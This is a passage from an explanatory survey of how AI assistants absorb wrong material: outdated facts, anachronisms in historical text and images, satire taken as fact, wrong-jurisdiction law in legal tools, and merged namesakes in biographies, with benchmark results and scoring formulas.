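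The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Other tests from 2026 use different methods, so they can't show how much the assistants have improved since. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC news over two weeks in February. Four scored above 90%, and GPT-5 scored 85.0%. Scores were 16 to 17 points lower on average when the chatbots weren't given options. More than 70% of the errors came from finding the wrong source or missing the relevant content, and the chatbots nearly always answered correctly once they had the right article.

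A quiet change to an old fact may be harder for a search to detect than same-day news. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and reported the results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, or missed that a policy or figure had changed.

Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* gives a rough idea of how often this happens. In July 2026, the marketing site asked 15 assistants 50 questions in both German and English. The facts behind 44 of the questions had recently changed. The assistants never invented a change, but 242 answers about changed facts were outdated or otherwise wrong. The site reports this as 16% of all 1,500 answers, but it is about 18% of the 1,320 answers about changed facts.

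Results ranged from no errors for Claude to 52 in 100 answers for Copilot. The site calls its counts directional and doesn't separate outdated answers from other mistakes. It attributes the differences to whether an assistant searched the web for every question, but Copilot visibly searched and still had the most errors.

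## Can models write from within a past period without anachronism?

Outdated documents put old facts into answers about the present. When someone asks for a letter from 1850 or a picture of the 18th century, the error usually runs the other way, because most of a model's training data is recent. An *anachronism* is something placed in a period to which it doesn't belong. It can be one of four kinds:

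- **Fact:** an encyclopedia entry supposedly from 1914 places Alsace in France, although it was then part of Germany.
- **Object:** a person in an 18th-century scene wears headphones.
- **Vocabulary:** an 1888 medical textbook calls the heartbeat the "primary driver" of blood flow, a phrase that was rare before 1960.
- **Attitude:** a travel book from 1910 describes a colony without the racial generalisations that were common in such books.

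People can check facts and objects for anachronism by looking up their dates, and models can do some of this checking. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), GPT-4.1 separated possible from impossible events involving US presidents with 91% to 99.8% accuracy. Vocabulary and attitude are harder to check because they are matters of degree.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and training on old books

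The simplest approach is to show a modern model some old prose and ask it to continue in the same style. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) tests this with GPT-4o and books first published between 1905 and 1914. Given a 1913 passage about photography, GPT-4o wrote about the needs of wildlife photographers and the appeal of candid shots.

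They compared it with two alternatives. One was GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on about 2,000 passages from the period. The other was GPT-1914, a small model that they trained from scratch on books from 1880 to 1914, at a cost of about $1,440. A separate model then estimated a publication date for every continuation, and the researchers measured how far these dates differed from those it gave to real passages. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

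JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

Here P and Q are the two distributions of dates, M is their average, and KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P(x) × log(P(x) / M(x)) over all dates x. Identical distributions score zero. The fine-tuned model scored 0.002 and GPT-1914 scored 0.006. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example of period prose and 0.350 with 20, so more examples didn't help.

A text can have the right general style and still contain modern ideas, so the researchers also asked human experts to judge the model's answers. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people understand differently today. One was about beriberi, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus instead of a poor diet. The researchers wrote a question for each passage, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 of these question-passage pairs at a time, and tested it on the rest. Experts judged whether single answers were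 plausible for 1914. In a second test, other experts tried to pick the real passage out of four.

| Source | Judged plausible | Chosen as the real passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 80.0% | 30% |
| Real passages | not tested | 56% |

The second test is more informative because it includes real passages for comparison. If all the imitations had been perfect, each source would have received about 25% of the choices. The experts also found the first task difficult, and their verdicts did not take into account giveaways such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which appeared in up to 20% of some models' answers.

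Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tentatively concluded that reliable simulation may require training on period text from the start. But neither human test included GPT-1914, and its prose was less coherent than GPT-4o's. The only evidence in its favour came from the model that estimated dates, and the fine-tuned model did just as well on that measure.

### How Chronologic scores historical writing

In September 2026, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues published *Chronologic*, a larger benchmark of 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. They avoided famous authors, whose books a model might have memorised, and looked for less common perspectives, such as the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and books published in Bombay and Tokyo.

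| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap | 359 | Supply a missing clause in a 1910 book about Argentina |
| Generation | 273 | Explain the soul's fate after death as a theosophical magazine might have in 1903 |
| Knowledge and inference | 234 | Name the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, as of 1924 |

The right answer to the antenna question is "insufficient information", because the device didn't exist until the 1940s.

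Each question comes with a description of its context, which can specify more than a date. One asks how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, from the perspective of Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922. Basu gave the credit to Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. One of the wrong options comes from a British colonial report of 1882 that credits Macaulay. It is a near miss because the source is a real historical text on the right topic but has the wrong point of view.

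Underwood and colleagues scored models in two ways. *Likelihood scoring* works for open-weight models and measures whether the model gives the authentic answer a higher probability than the wrong options. In *free generation*, the model writes its own answer. For 520 of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared that answer with the authentic one, without knowing which was which, and the model's answer passed if it was judged at least as good.

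The other 346 questions, including all the generation ones, needed a finer scale. Claude Sonnet 5 compared each answer with several authentic and wrong ones, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the results into strengths, much as chess ratings come from the results of games:

P(answer i beats answer j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

Here θ is an answer's strength. The final score depends on how far the strength of a model's answer falls below the average for authentic answers. The researchers set the scale so that authentic answers, held out and scored the same way, average 90.

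One question, put to a US Army engineer in 1861, is whether rifled guns will replace large smooth-bore ones. The two authentic answers had strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, averaging 2.87. GPT-4o's answer had a strength of −1.65 and scored 15.9 out of 100. It recommended using both types "until rifled technology matures further". That phrase probably cost it points, because an engineer in 1861 couldn't have been so sure which type would win. The main anachronism is this certainty, which depends on later knowledge, rather than the wording.

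### Two judges of style

Small differences in wording can also change the meaning. In an example from *Chronologic*, a modern model wrote "primary driver" where the real 1888 textbook reads "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke". The textbook's wording implies a single cause, whereas "primary driver" leaves room for others. Neither people nor general-purpose models catch such differences reliably, so Underwood and colleagues trained two smaller models to catch them.

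The first estimates when a passage was written. It learned from 66,000 passages spread evenly over the decades from the 1700s to the 2020s. Its estimates are imprecise for short texts, so the researchers compared each answer with real passages of similar date and length, and recorded how modern it looked as a percentile. If a model's answers were indistinguishable from real ones, these percentiles would spread evenly between 0 and 1. The score for *date fidelity* is:

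100 × (1 − max(0, W − W₀) / (0.5 − W₀))

W is the distance between the model's percentiles and an even spread, and W₀ is the distance real passages have by chance. For example, if W₀ is 0.02 and W is 0.26, the score is 100 × (1 − 0.24 / 0.48), or 50.

The second judge distinguishes human writing of the period from imitations by language models. It correctly classified about 88% of passages it hadn't seen. Its score for *human authenticity* also uses real passages as the baseline.

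### The right decade, but still a pastiche

These are some of the results for free generation:

| Model | Filling gaps | Generation | Knowledge | Date fidelity | Human authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, tuned for chat | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
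| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong contexts | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | 91.0 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 23.7 |

GPT-5.6 has the best generation score, 71.7, compared with 90 for authentic answers. In a test with human readers, each 10-point difference between two models' scores raised the chance that a reader preferred the higher-scoring model's answer by about 5 percentage points. If this also holds for authentic answers, readers would prefer them to GPT-5.6's about 59% of the time. That gap is modest, and it has narrowed quickly since GPT-4o, which scored 26.0.

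GPT-6-Astra is nearly perfect on date fidelity but scores only 23.7 on human authenticity. Its prose suits the decade but is still recognisable as a language model's. Underwood and colleagues advise against giving the authenticity score much weight, because fine-tuning can easily raise it. For example, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 340 examples raised its authenticity score from 11.9 to 88.4, while its score for filling gaps fell from 65.6 to 38.9.

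To test whether models use the context at all, the researchers shuffled the descriptions so that GPT-5.4 received each question with another question's context. The generation score fell by 13.7 points and the other two scores by 6 to 7. The context therefore matters, but GPT-5.4 with the wrong contexts still beat GPT-4.1 with the right ones, so some of the score must come from clues in the question or from general writing quality.

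Models were also better at judging answers than at writing them. The researchers took answers that scored below 50 and asked the model that wrote each one to choose between it and the authentic answer. All the reasoning models chose the authentic answer more often than chance, in 71% to 84% of cases. A model could perhaps use this ability to revise its drafts, though in ordinary use it would have no authentic answer to compare them with. The result also means a multiple-choice test would overstate how well a model can write.

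The recent models often caricature old prose by exaggerating the features that differ most from modern norms. They add "thee" and "thou" to the dialogue of novels where they don't fit, or make female characters too pious. An imitation can also describe its period from the outside. One wrong option for the question about the soul begins "According to Theosophical doctrine", which a theosophist writing for other theosophists would hardly need to say.

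Missing detail can also reveal an imitation. In an informal test, Claude Opus 5 identified a fake description of a dress because the description had three clauses about a sleeve but named no fabric. The real description, from an American ladies' magazine of 1871, lists piqué, nainsook and Valenciennes lace.

These results have limits. Claude models did the judging, so the researchers didn't rank Anthropic's own products. Two-thirds of the questions cover the years after 1880, and published texts overrepresent the educated and wealthy.

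### The case for models trained only on old text

A model trained on no modern text should have nothing modern to blend into its answers. The best-known attempt is Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web text, so comparing the two models can separate the effect of the training data from that of the design.

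Likelihood scoring in *Chronologic* gives the strongest evidence for this approach. The table shows how often each model assigned the highest probability to the authentic answer.

| Model | Filling gaps | Generation | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Talkie's modern twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% |

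Modern models can do worse than random guessing here because they tend to choose the options in modern wording. Talkie's advantage matters to historians who want to compare how likely a statement was in different decades or genres. But fine-tuning on only 119 old books brought Qwen close to Talkie at filling gaps, and even Talkie's scores are too low for such research.

Free generation gives the opposite ranking. Talkie's generation score of 32.9 is above GPT-4o's but less than half of GPT-5.6's. Talkie also isn't the best at matching a given decade, which a model trained on a whole century of text still has to learn to do. Its answers looked about 13 years too modern on average, probably because more of its training text comes from the later part of the period.

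Keeping modern material out of the training data is also difficult. When someone asked Talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of his laws. It also had some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. According to Levine and colleagues, such leaks can come from documents with the wrong date or from old books with modern introductions and footnotes. Modern text-recognition software can also insert present-day facts when it transcribes old pages. Older software avoids this but makes many errors. A model trained on its transcriptions reaches only 30% of the performance it would have with human transcriptions and the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raises that to 70%.

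Training a model to hold a conversation brings in more modern influence. Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar books as examples of questions and answers, but then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade Talkie's replies. After this training, an earlier version of Talkie wrote in lists, like a web article.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to prevent anachronism in TypewriterLM, a model with 7 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Each reply in its conversation training could contain only words from a passage of that period, plus common function words such as "the". Modern models still helped write or select some of the training examples.

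They then asked several period-only models about 1,744 historical events:

| Model | Events before its cutoff, right year | Same, looser standard | Events after its cutoff, looser standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, tuned for chat | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, best version | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The looser standard accepts an answer that describes the event correctly but gives the wrong year. The leakage rates in the last column are low partly because the models recall little of anything. A stronger model trained on the same data would probably reveal more leaks. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that began before 1913 but continued for decades. The library catalogue listed only the year each journal started.

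Ordinary tests may underrate these models because the questions are in modern English. When Luo and colleagues had a set of common-sense questions rewritten in older prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the modern Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, still well above TypewriterLM's.

*Lüshi-1840* (2026) applies the approach to classical Chinese. For chatbots that play historical characters, however, *Chronologic* favours large modern models that can reason about the period. Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing chatbots of this kind may come from more self-criticism rather than from ignorance of the present. The case for period-only models is stronger when later knowledge would spoil the experiment, such as a test of whether a model could have predicted an event.

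### Modern objects in old pictures

Image models make similar mistakes. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, combined 100 everyday activities with ten periods in prompts such as "A person listening to music in the 18th century". Three open models, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell, each made ten images per prompt, 30,000 in total.

Nobody could list every possible anachronism in advance, so the researchers automated the search in two stages:

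1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the prompt and proposes objects that might wrongly appear. For the music prompt, it might propose audio devices. It also writes a yes-or-no question for each, such as whether the person is using headphones.
2. Three models that can process images answer each question, and the majority decides.

They then calculated two measures for each object:

frequency = images that contain the object / all images

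severity = images that contain the object / images for which the language model proposed it

The table shows the approximate share of images with at least one anachronism:

| Model | 17th and 18th centuries | 19th century | 20th century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 15% | over 20% | 17% |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 12–13% | 12–13% | 12–13% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | under 5% | under 5% | under 5% |

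When the prompt named a decade, Stable Diffusion 3 produced anachronisms most often for the 1930s, in 25% of images, compared with 10% for the 1990s.

Modern clothing was the most common anachronism overall but had a low severity. GPT-4o proposed it as a possible anachronism for almost every prompt, but it appeared in at most 9.4% of the images checked for it in any century. Irons and audio devices were rarer because few prompts involve ironing or music, but when one did, Stable Diffusion 3 often drew the modern version. The activity apparently influenced the image more than the date did, much as a common association can outweigh the decisive word in a text prompt.

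The date strongly affected style. Stable Diffusion XL made 93% of its 17th-century images look like engravings, although the prompts didn't ask for any style. When the researchers asked for photorealistic images, the share fell only to 83%. The model seems to have learned both what a period contained and what surviving pictures from it look like.

The anachronism rates are rough estimates. The automatic method agreed with human judgments on 75% of a sample of Stable Diffusion 3's images, so it disagreed about as often as it found anachronisms. It can also miss objects that the language model didn't propose.

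The three image models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro, partly on how faithfully they reconstruct the real world. GPT Image 2 had the best overall score, 65.2 out of 100 for English prompts, but that score also covers image quality, aesthetics and creativity, so it can't show how often the newer models put modern objects into old scenes.

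### Seeing the object is not enough

In *Synthetic History*, a language model first identifies objects that don't belong in the period, so the second stage of the search only checks whether they are present. A vision model that has to make both judgments can detect an object and still fail to recognize that it doesn't belong.

Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AnachroBench* with 1,600 real photographs from eight countries, taken between 1870 and 1929. They edited a copy of each to include an object that became common only after 1930, such as a golf cart or a helicopter. They asked each model whether the object was in the picture and, separately, whether the scene was consistent with the stated country and period. The second column of the table counts only the altered pictures in which the model detected the object.

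| Model | Rejected the scene after seeing the object | Hard pairs | Hard pairs, with the object's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.2% | 60.7% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 10.7% | 92.9% |
| CogVLM2-19B | 63.7% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 62.6% | 7.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 22.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

People rejected 88.9% of the scenes, though they assessed a smaller sample. Llama-3.2-11B was among the best at identifying the objects but accepted most of the scenes. Models rejected scenes with familiar-looking objects less often than scenes with dramatic ones. Averaged over all 18 models in the study, the rejection rate was 20.1% when models identified a traffic cone and 59.9% when they identified a helicopter.

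The last two columns cover 84 pairs of pictures chosen because most of the six models had failed on them. A model scored on a pair only if it accepted the original and rejected the altered copy. When Park and colleagues added the date when the object was invented or became common, GPT-4o's score rose from 10.7% to 92.9%. Llama-3.2-11B didn't improve at all, so supplying the missing fact helps only if the model uses it.

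## How does material of the wrong genre or jurisdiction get in?

A source can have the right subject and date but be the wrong kind of text, such as a joke instead of advice. It can also be a real law from somewhere the user doesn't live. In both cases, the wording may closely match the question, while the clue that rules the source out is elsewhere, such as in the website's name or the legal code's title.

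### Jokes taken as fact

In May 2024, Google began showing all US users AI Overviews, answers that a language model writes from search results. Fortune (2024) reported that one of them recommended eating rocks for their minerals, apparently based on an article in the satirical newspaper The Onion. Another suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese in place.

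Google's *AI Overviews*, a post about these errors, attributes the rocks answer to a "data void". Almost nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, so few serious pages covered the subject. The satirical article did, and a geological software company had republished the article on its site. That copy probably looked like a better source on rocks than the original. The glue advice came from a discussion forum.

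Google also wrote that AI Overviews generally don't make things up because they rely on top web results. This didn't prevent the answer about rocks, because that answer matched its source. The company has since limited satire, humour and forum posts in these answers. It found policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries, but that figure covers harmful or obscene answers, so it doesn't measure how often a joke gets through. User reports are also a poor basis for estimating a rate, because many of the screenshots people shared were fake.

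Later in 2024, 9to5Google reported that AI Overviews were recommending glue again, this time from news articles about the original mistake. These articles were reliable, but they quoted the advice to make fun of it.

A case from April 2025 shows how a joke can lose its label. According to the BBC's *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'*, the journalist Ben Black published a fake story in 2020 claiming that Guinness World Records had recognised the Welsh town of Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He marked it as a prank the same afternoon, but a national news site had copied it by the next day. Five years later, an AI Overview and a website for learner drivers repeated the claim.

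These cases are anecdotal. The closest measurement is *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), which tested 17 models on questions drawn from reliable sources, satirical sites and misleading forum posts. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National wins an election. A wrong answer described a confidential Italian plan and cited the newspaper Le Monde as its source.

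Telling the models to be brief significantly weakened their resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 cases, by up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a short answer leaves too little room to explain why a premise is false. But the test doesn't show how well a model recognises satire in a retrieved page, because the models had no search results to read and the scores combine satire with other false material.

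### When the output drifts into another style

A model's output can also be in the wrong genre even when no retrieved source caused the problem. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) gave models a piece of human writing and asked for the next 500 words in the same style, tone and diction. It then compared the results with human writing on 66 grammatical and rhetorical features.

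*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) reports that models trained to follow instructions used present participial clauses, such as "smiling at the crowd", two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalisations (nouns made from other words, such as "development") 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate, although a rare word can have a very high ratio and still make little difference to most texts. Llama's base versions, which had no instruction training, imitated people better, which suggests that instruction training causes much of the difference.

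*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) tested 16 models on many genres of British English. Each model received the first 500 words of a text and continued it, and the researchers compared its continuation with the real one. Their method combines 67 features into six dimensions of style. One runs from "involved" writing, which resembles conversation, to "informational" writing, and another measures how narrative a text is.

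Human texts also change as they go on. The researchers therefore divided each model's average difference from the real continuation by a measure of this natural variation:

b = average of (real continuation − model's continuation) / standard error of the change between the two human parts

If a model scores 6 points below the real texts on average and the standard error is 0.5, b is 12. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, so a large b means the drift is systematic, but a reader might not notice it.

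Most models wrote in a more informational style than the originals and referred to things more explicitly, but they reproduced narrative style fairly well. Their writing was also less abstract, which doesn't fit a simple shift towards academic prose. Some models stayed very close to the originals. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes the collections of model-written text used in this work, reports that the drift differs by model and genre, so there is no single "AI language". The models did better in English than in Czech.

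Drift also affects text that a person has already written. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models revising human essays cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%, whereas human revisers typically changed each word class by less than 5%. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. A personal essay can therefore become impersonal without the writer asking for it.

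Image models can also add a style that the prompt didn't request. In *Synthetic History*, Stable Diffusion XL gave most of its 17th-century scenes an engraved look.

### Whose law applies?

People often ask about taxes or benefits without naming a country. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tests which country's rules models assume. Wang and Suresh gave seven models 60 short prompts, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", each in English and Mandarin Chinese and under three sets of instructions. They labelled all 2,520 answers by hand.

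When the instructions required a single answer, 74.5% of answers to English prompts used US rules and 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts used Chinese rules. Without that requirement, answers in English more often stayed general or compared countries. A user's language is weak evidence of where they live, so a Chinese speaker in Germany could easily get the wrong rules. Wang and Suresh also cite an anecdotal report of accountants correcting AI advice that applied US tax rules to Canadians.

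Naming the jurisdiction helps, although models can still mix up several legal systems in one answer. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the laws of China, California and Germany. In one scenario, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. In China, the contract may depend on a guardian ratifying it. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany a legal representative may need to consent to it.

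The models answered for one jurisdiction, chose the right combination of conclusions for all three, or matched each conclusion to its jurisdiction:

| Model | One jurisdiction | Right combination | All three matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% |

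Yang and colleagues interpret the drop in the last column as a failure to connect rules with jurisdictions, but that may be only part of the explanation. GPT-5.6 matched each jurisdiction correctly about half the time, which implies that it got all three wrong in more than 40% of cases. Swapping two jurisdictions' rules would leave the third right, so the task format may have caused some of these errors. The researchers also kept only questions on which three other leading models agreed, which helps explain the high scores in the first two columns but makes the low scores in the last more puzzling. Llama's errors look more like real mix-ups, since it matched California correctly in 77.8% of cases and China in only 42.4%.

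Models may also be much more accurate about one law than a similar one. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), three models cited the right article of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, 94% to 100% of the time. For Saudi Arabia's data protection law, they cited the right article 6.5% to 40% of the time, and most of the other answers gave a specific but wrong article. These results don't show whether the wrong article numbers came from the GDPR.

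### Overruled cases in legal research tools

Commercial legal research tools search curated databases, but they can still return law that doesn't apply. In *Hallucination-Free?*, researchers at Stanford and Yale tested three of these tools in spring 2024 with 202 questions, 70 of which were about differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law. They registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't pick ones the tools had failed.

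Legal experts graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim or didn't apply. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. The last column shows the share of hallucinated answers that involved inapplicable authority.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Inapplicable authority |
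|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 38% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 23% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 34% |

Multiplying the last two columns shows that inapplicable authority contributed to roughly 6% to 8% of all answers. The category includes the wrong jurisdiction, statute or court as well as overruled cases, so there is no separate rate for each. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates for everyday research could be lower.

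In *Arturo D.*, a California court allowed police to search a car when the driver couldn't produce identification. In one answer, Lexis presented the decision as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overruled it. A court has to describe an old rule to reject it, so the overruling case can look like support for the rule, much as the news articles about glue looked like advice. Practical Law similarly applied an abortion standard that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, although all three articles it cited discussed the change.

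Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. One answer described an exception in wording found in only one search result, a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. The researchers suspect that Westlaw adds citations after the model has written its answer and leaves out cases marked as bad law. If so, the incorrect rule stays in the answer, but readers don't see the citation that could have warned them about it.

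### Newer tests of legal tools

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer Westlaw and Lexis tools that compare laws across US states. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, with answers from a US Department of Labor survey. Westlaw was right 58% of the time and Lexis 64%. STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped develop, reached 83%.

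The two commercial tools made opposite errors. Westlaw found 91% of the provisions it should have found, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis found only 29%. Judging from Westlaw's 596 false positives, the right answer was "yes" for about 40% of the questions, so a tool that always answered "no" would have been right about 60% of the time.

Both tools often cited provisions with similar keywords from another area of law, such as employment discrimination. When asked whether a state can deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, Westlaw wrongly answered "yes" for 20 states, in some cases because it had misread laws about deducting child support. Only 2 of STARA's 181 apparent false positives came from using the wrong state's law. STARA also cited a Michigan formula that applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000. The formula is still in the state's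 code, so even an up-to-date collection can contain expired rules.

These scores probably understate the tools' accuracy. Of STARA's 181 apparent false positives, 135 were real provisions that the government survey had missed, and counting them as correct raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. Afane and colleagues didn't make the same correction for the commercial tools, but only 5 of the 47 apparent false positives they checked for Westlaw were right. Westlaw also limited questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanatory context.

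Vals AI's *VLAIR* reported more favourable results for other products. In July 2025, ChatGPT and three specialised tools scored 74% to 78% on 200 US legal questions, compared with 69% for lawyers working without generative AI. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's didn't fall. But the prompts specified which jurisdiction to search, so the test shows little about whether the products can identify the right one themselves. Vals AI also has a customer relationship with at least one of the companies.

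In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) found unsupported or contradicted claims in 8% to 20% of answers from the best of eight systems. Only 3 of their 317 main questions depended on a jurisdiction or date, so the result is weak evidence about errors caused by inapplicable law.

Court records show that such errors reach real cases, but not how often. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The total doesn't separate invented cases from real ones that don't support the argument, and Taranukhin and Shwartz point out that recent incidents include both. In October 2026, a US federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

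## How can a blended answer be detected?

Looking up a citation shows that the source exists, but not that it fits the question. Many automatic checks go further by splitting an answer into short claims and searching for support for each one. A blended answer can still pass these checks because its claims may all be true but describe different people or things.

### A biography of two men

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and a figure in American football. Llama 2 13B used retrieved Wikipedia passages to write a biography of a Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970, which combined the swimmer's birth year with the football figure's death year.

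A widely used measure called *FActScore* counts how many claims a knowledge source supports:

FActScore = supported claims / all claims

Wikipedia supports every claim in this biography, so it scores 100%, although no such man existed.

Chiang and Lee's alternative, *D-FActScore*, also takes into account whom each claim seems to be about:

1. Split the paragraph into short claims.
2. Group the claims that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person.
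3. Find the Wikipedia page that best fits each group.
4. Check every claim in the group against that page only.

The score is again the share of claims that are supported. Suppose an architect and a cyclist are both called Martin Vale, and a model writes a ten-claim biography. The architect's page supports six claims, the cyclist's page supports three others, and neither page supports the last.

| How the biography reads | FActScore | D-FActScore |
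|---|---|---|
| As the life of one man | (6 + 3) / 10 = 90% | 6 / 10 = 60% |
| As two lives, clearly separated | (6 + 3) / 10 = 90% | (6 + 3) / 10 = 90% |

Chiang and Lee collected 500 ambiguous names and had people score 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People the text seems to describe | People it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
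| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

FActScore and D-FActScore differed by 8 to 16 points for Llama and Tulu. Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore because it copied the passages more closely, but lower on D-FActScore because it was worse at keeping namesakes apart. An automatic version of the measure, run on all 500 names and five models, gave smaller gaps of 1.5 to 11 points. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are better evidence about the measure than about how often current models merge namesakes.

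### An order for the checks

A reviewer can save work by starting with the checks that could make the others unnecessary. If a passage comes from another company's contract, it doesn't matter how well it supports the claim. A sensible order is:

1. Is it the right document?
2. Is it about the right person, company or drug?
3. Does it apply to the right date?
4. Does it support the claim?
5. Did the model actually use it?

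The early questions often need only a title and a few lines of text, while the last one usually means running the model again.

### The right document

A reviewer can check a single answer by comparing the cited document's title, parties and version with what the question asks about. Across a whole system, document-level mismatch measures how often the search returns the wrong document, but not whether the model used that document in its answer.

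Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, trace wrong claims back to the retrieved chunks. Their method needs a reference answer. A language model splits both the reference and the system's answer into claims, then checks which claims each chunk supports. A chunk counts as relevant if it supports at least one claim in the reference. Here is how the method would score an invented answer with ten claims:

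| Claims | Correct? | Supported by | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | yes | a retrieved chunk | |
| 1 | yes | no chunk | self-knowledge, 10% |
| 1 | no | a relevant chunk | relevant noise sensitivity, 10% |
| 2 | no | only an irrelevant chunk | irrelevant noise sensitivity, 20% |
| 1 | no | no chunk | hallucination, 10% |

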